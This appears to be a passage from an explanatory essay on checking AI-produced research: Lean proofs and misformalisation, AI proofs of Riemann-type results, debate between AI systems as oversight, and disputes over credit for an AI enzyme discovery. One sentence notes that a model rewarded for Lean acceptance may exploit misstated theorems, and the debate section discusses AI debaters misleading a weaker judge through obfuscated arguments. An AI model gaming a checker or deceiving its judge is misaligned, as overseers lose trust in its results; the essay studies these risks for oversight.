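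Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn pioneered some of the techniques used in the proof and helped to work through it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that by late October Dunn believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, although no journal had finished reviewing it. Few of the other manuscripts will get reviewers who know their methods this well.

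Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI confirmed the results. That seems to be a mistake, since International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed them.

### How Lean checks a proof

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author first translates it into Lean: for all whole numbers a and b, if a and b are even, then a + b is even.

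Every word in that statement needs a fixed definition. Most authors take theirs from Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Mathlib defines an even number as one that equals r + r for some r.

The author then supplies the steps. If a = r + r and b = s + s, then a + b = (r + s) + (r + s), which has the required form. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails.

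Finally, anyone can use Lean to list the axioms that the proof relies on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard ones. If the author filled a gap with Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, the list includes an extra axiom.

All of this evidence comes from the author, but here that doesn't matter, because the kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. Unlike Stephen Glass's notes, a forged formal proof would have to pass that check. The kernel could have a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

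### What the check leaves to people

Lean accepts this theorem:

```lean
theorem strange (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n > 5) (h₂ : n < 3) : n = 100 := by omega
```

In words, every natural number that is above 5 and below 3 equals 100. No such number exists, and in logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof is valid. The proof would still be valid if "n = 100" were replaced with the Riemann hypothesis, but it would show nothing about prime numbers. Checking the list of axioms would not reveal the problem, because the contradiction is in the theorem's own assumptions.

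A contradiction between two short assumptions is easy to spot, but a research theorem may have a dozen assumptions, each built on definitions that take pages to explain. A good test is to ask for an example that satisfies all the assumptions at once, since one example proves that they don't contradict each other.

A definition can also mean something slightly different from what the author intended. When Lean subtracts one natural number from another, the answer can't go below zero, so 3 − 101 is 0. Suppose someone states the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as "there are infinitely many pairs of different primes p and q with p − q ≤ 2". Every pair in which p is the smaller prime then qualifies, so the statement is easy to prove. *Formal Conjectures*, a library of unsolved problems stated in Lean, asks its contributors to look for such "misformalisations".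 These errors matter more when a model writes the proofs, because a model that gets credit whenever Lean accepts its work may exploit them, whether or not that counts as cheating.

A formal proof of the right statement may still differ from the proof in the accompanying paper. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and published a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the two and found that they don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. If so, the Lean check supports the theorem but not the paper's argument, which is the one people are trying to learn from.

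Lean also can't check whether a theorem is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a list named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers that the list's keeper had missed. Formally checking those solutions would not have caught the mistake.

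### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines in 175,187 files, with only a four-page note in English. An expert who read the note told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that "it reads like it was written by an insane person", and that only the Lean proof made it worth taking seriously.

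Within days, Sutherland and the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib had checked for most of the possible errors. The table draws on unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Possible fault | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The code proves something easier | Two tools compared its statement with the definition already in Mathlib | Identical |
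| The proof assumes something unproved | List of axioms | The three standard ones |
| A step doesn't follow | Lean's kernel, on every file | Accepted |
| The kernel has a bug | Several independent checkers, two of them with formal proofs that they can't accept a wrong proof | Accepted |
| Malicious code interferes with the checker | The checkers read an inert export, not the original files | Accepted |

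The comparison with Mathlib is especially valuable because Mathlib's definition predates Alpöge's proof, so he couldn't have adjusted it to suit. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* states that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. That leaves out the possibility that Mathlib's definition was wrong. Sutherland addressed this by testing whether the proof could also yield another statement equivalent to the hypothesis, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). No human could read the proof in a lifetime, but one of the independent checkers accepted it in about three minutes.

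Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered much of the mathematics around the proof. John Hardwig thought that a chain of people vouching for one another must end with someone who has the evidence, but here the chain ends with a program. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

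Alpöge's proof also settles the main claim in OpenAI's quasi-Riemann manuscripts, because if every relevant zero has real part 1/2, none has real part above 7/8. OpenAI's arguments could still be unsound, since a faulty proof can have a true conclusion.

Outsiders can't run any of these checks on a proof they haven't seen. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it.

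### Debate between AI systems

Most claims outside mathematics can't have a formal proof, and many of OpenAI's theorems don't have one yet. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a different method, in which two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than either of them.

Suppose Alice, one of the systems, defends a 50-page argument. She breaks it into a few smaller claims that together imply the conclusion. Bob, her opponent, picks the one he thinks is false. Alice breaks that claim into smaller ones, Bob picks again, and they continue until the dispute is over something like a single line of algebra, which the judge can check unaided and without reading the rest of the argument. The hope is that lying is a losing strategy, because an honest opponent can always steer the debate towards the lie.

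But Bob has to know which step is false. Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, exactly one is false, and Bob can tell the conclusion is wrong but can't locate the flaw. If he picks a step at random, he has a 1% chance of finding it. Otherwise Alice defends a true step, the judge sees Bob lose, and the false conclusion stands. Alice may not know where the flaw is either, so questioning her won't help. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It arose unplanned in debate experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

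*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has Bob give each step a probability of being true instead of picking one. Alice must then choose a step and say whether his probability is too high or too low, and they debate that step in the same way.

In the example, Bob can give every step 99%. Alice has to find one where he is clearly wrong, and if she can't locate the flaw, she has no reliable way to do so. If the chances were independent, the probability that all 100 steps are true would be

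0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

so the judge shouldn't accept the conclusion. Bob has expressed a justified doubt about the whole argument without having to say which step is at fault.

But a correct argument can suffer in the same way. If Bob is honestly 99% sure of each step in a sound 100-step proof, the judge gets the same 37%. The method therefore needs an assumption called stability, roughly that small changes in the probabilities shouldn't greatly affect the conclusion. According to the paper, an honest estimator can still defeat false arguments without this assumption, but the method may no longer be useful for establishing true ones. Long proofs seem to fit the assumption poorly, since one wrong sign invalidated three of OpenAI's manuscripts. A claim that rests on several separate lines of evidence should do better.

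The 2025 result is a theorem, and the best-known experiments tested simpler forms of debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges two-choice questions about stories the judges couldn't read. Two language models that could read the story argued for opposite answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and a weaker language model acting as judge improved from 48% to 76%.

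Those are large gains, but the debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed for the judge that the quotes were real, so the judge had some independent evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate also helped with this kind of reading task, but results were mixed when the judge already had the same information as the debaters. A judge with a 100-page proof is in that position, and needs help to understand it. Both experiments used models that are now far out of date, so today's models might do better, or might be better at misleading the judge.

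### Anthropic's enzymes and who found them

Even a perfect check of a result wouldn't show where the idea came from. On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new system of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents searched a database for 21 hours, and one of them found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembles the one in CRISPR, a bacterial system that biologists use to edit genes. Nobody has yet shown what the new system does.

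Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years without publishing. He had used Claude for much of that time. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

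Anthropic told The Irish Times that it didn't train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists can't see them, and that it knew of no published work describing the system (*Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group also discovered that pattern, more than a year ago.

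Nobody in this dispute suspects that data were invented, as people did with the MIT paper on AI and materials. Repeating the search would not show whether Claude had worked alone or had absorbed Mestre's drafts, because another laboratory would be equally likely to find exactly the same sequences in either case. Mestre could show what he knew and when by giving a third party his dated drafts and chat history, but this would establish only that he found the pattern first. Both groups used data from the same 2022 experiment, so they could easily have found it independently.

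Anthropic controls the training data needed to check whether Mestre's work reached the model. An outside auditor could search those data for phrases that occur only in his drafts. A match would be strong evidence for his suspicion, but finding none would be weaker evidence against it, because someone could have paraphrased the drafts or passed the idea on in another form. Anthropic could also publish the exact prompts it gave the agents, which would show how much direction its scientists provided.

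Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies it. Checking its Lean proof can't settle the dispute, because the proof would pass the kernel either way. The company also says that nearly every manuscript in the October release came from one prompt to one agent. Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

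Hexagon, a new server for mathematical preprints, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and to disclose how much of it they understand. OpenAI's manuscripts list only "OpenAI" as the author, so a reader who finds a gap in one doesn't know which person to ask.
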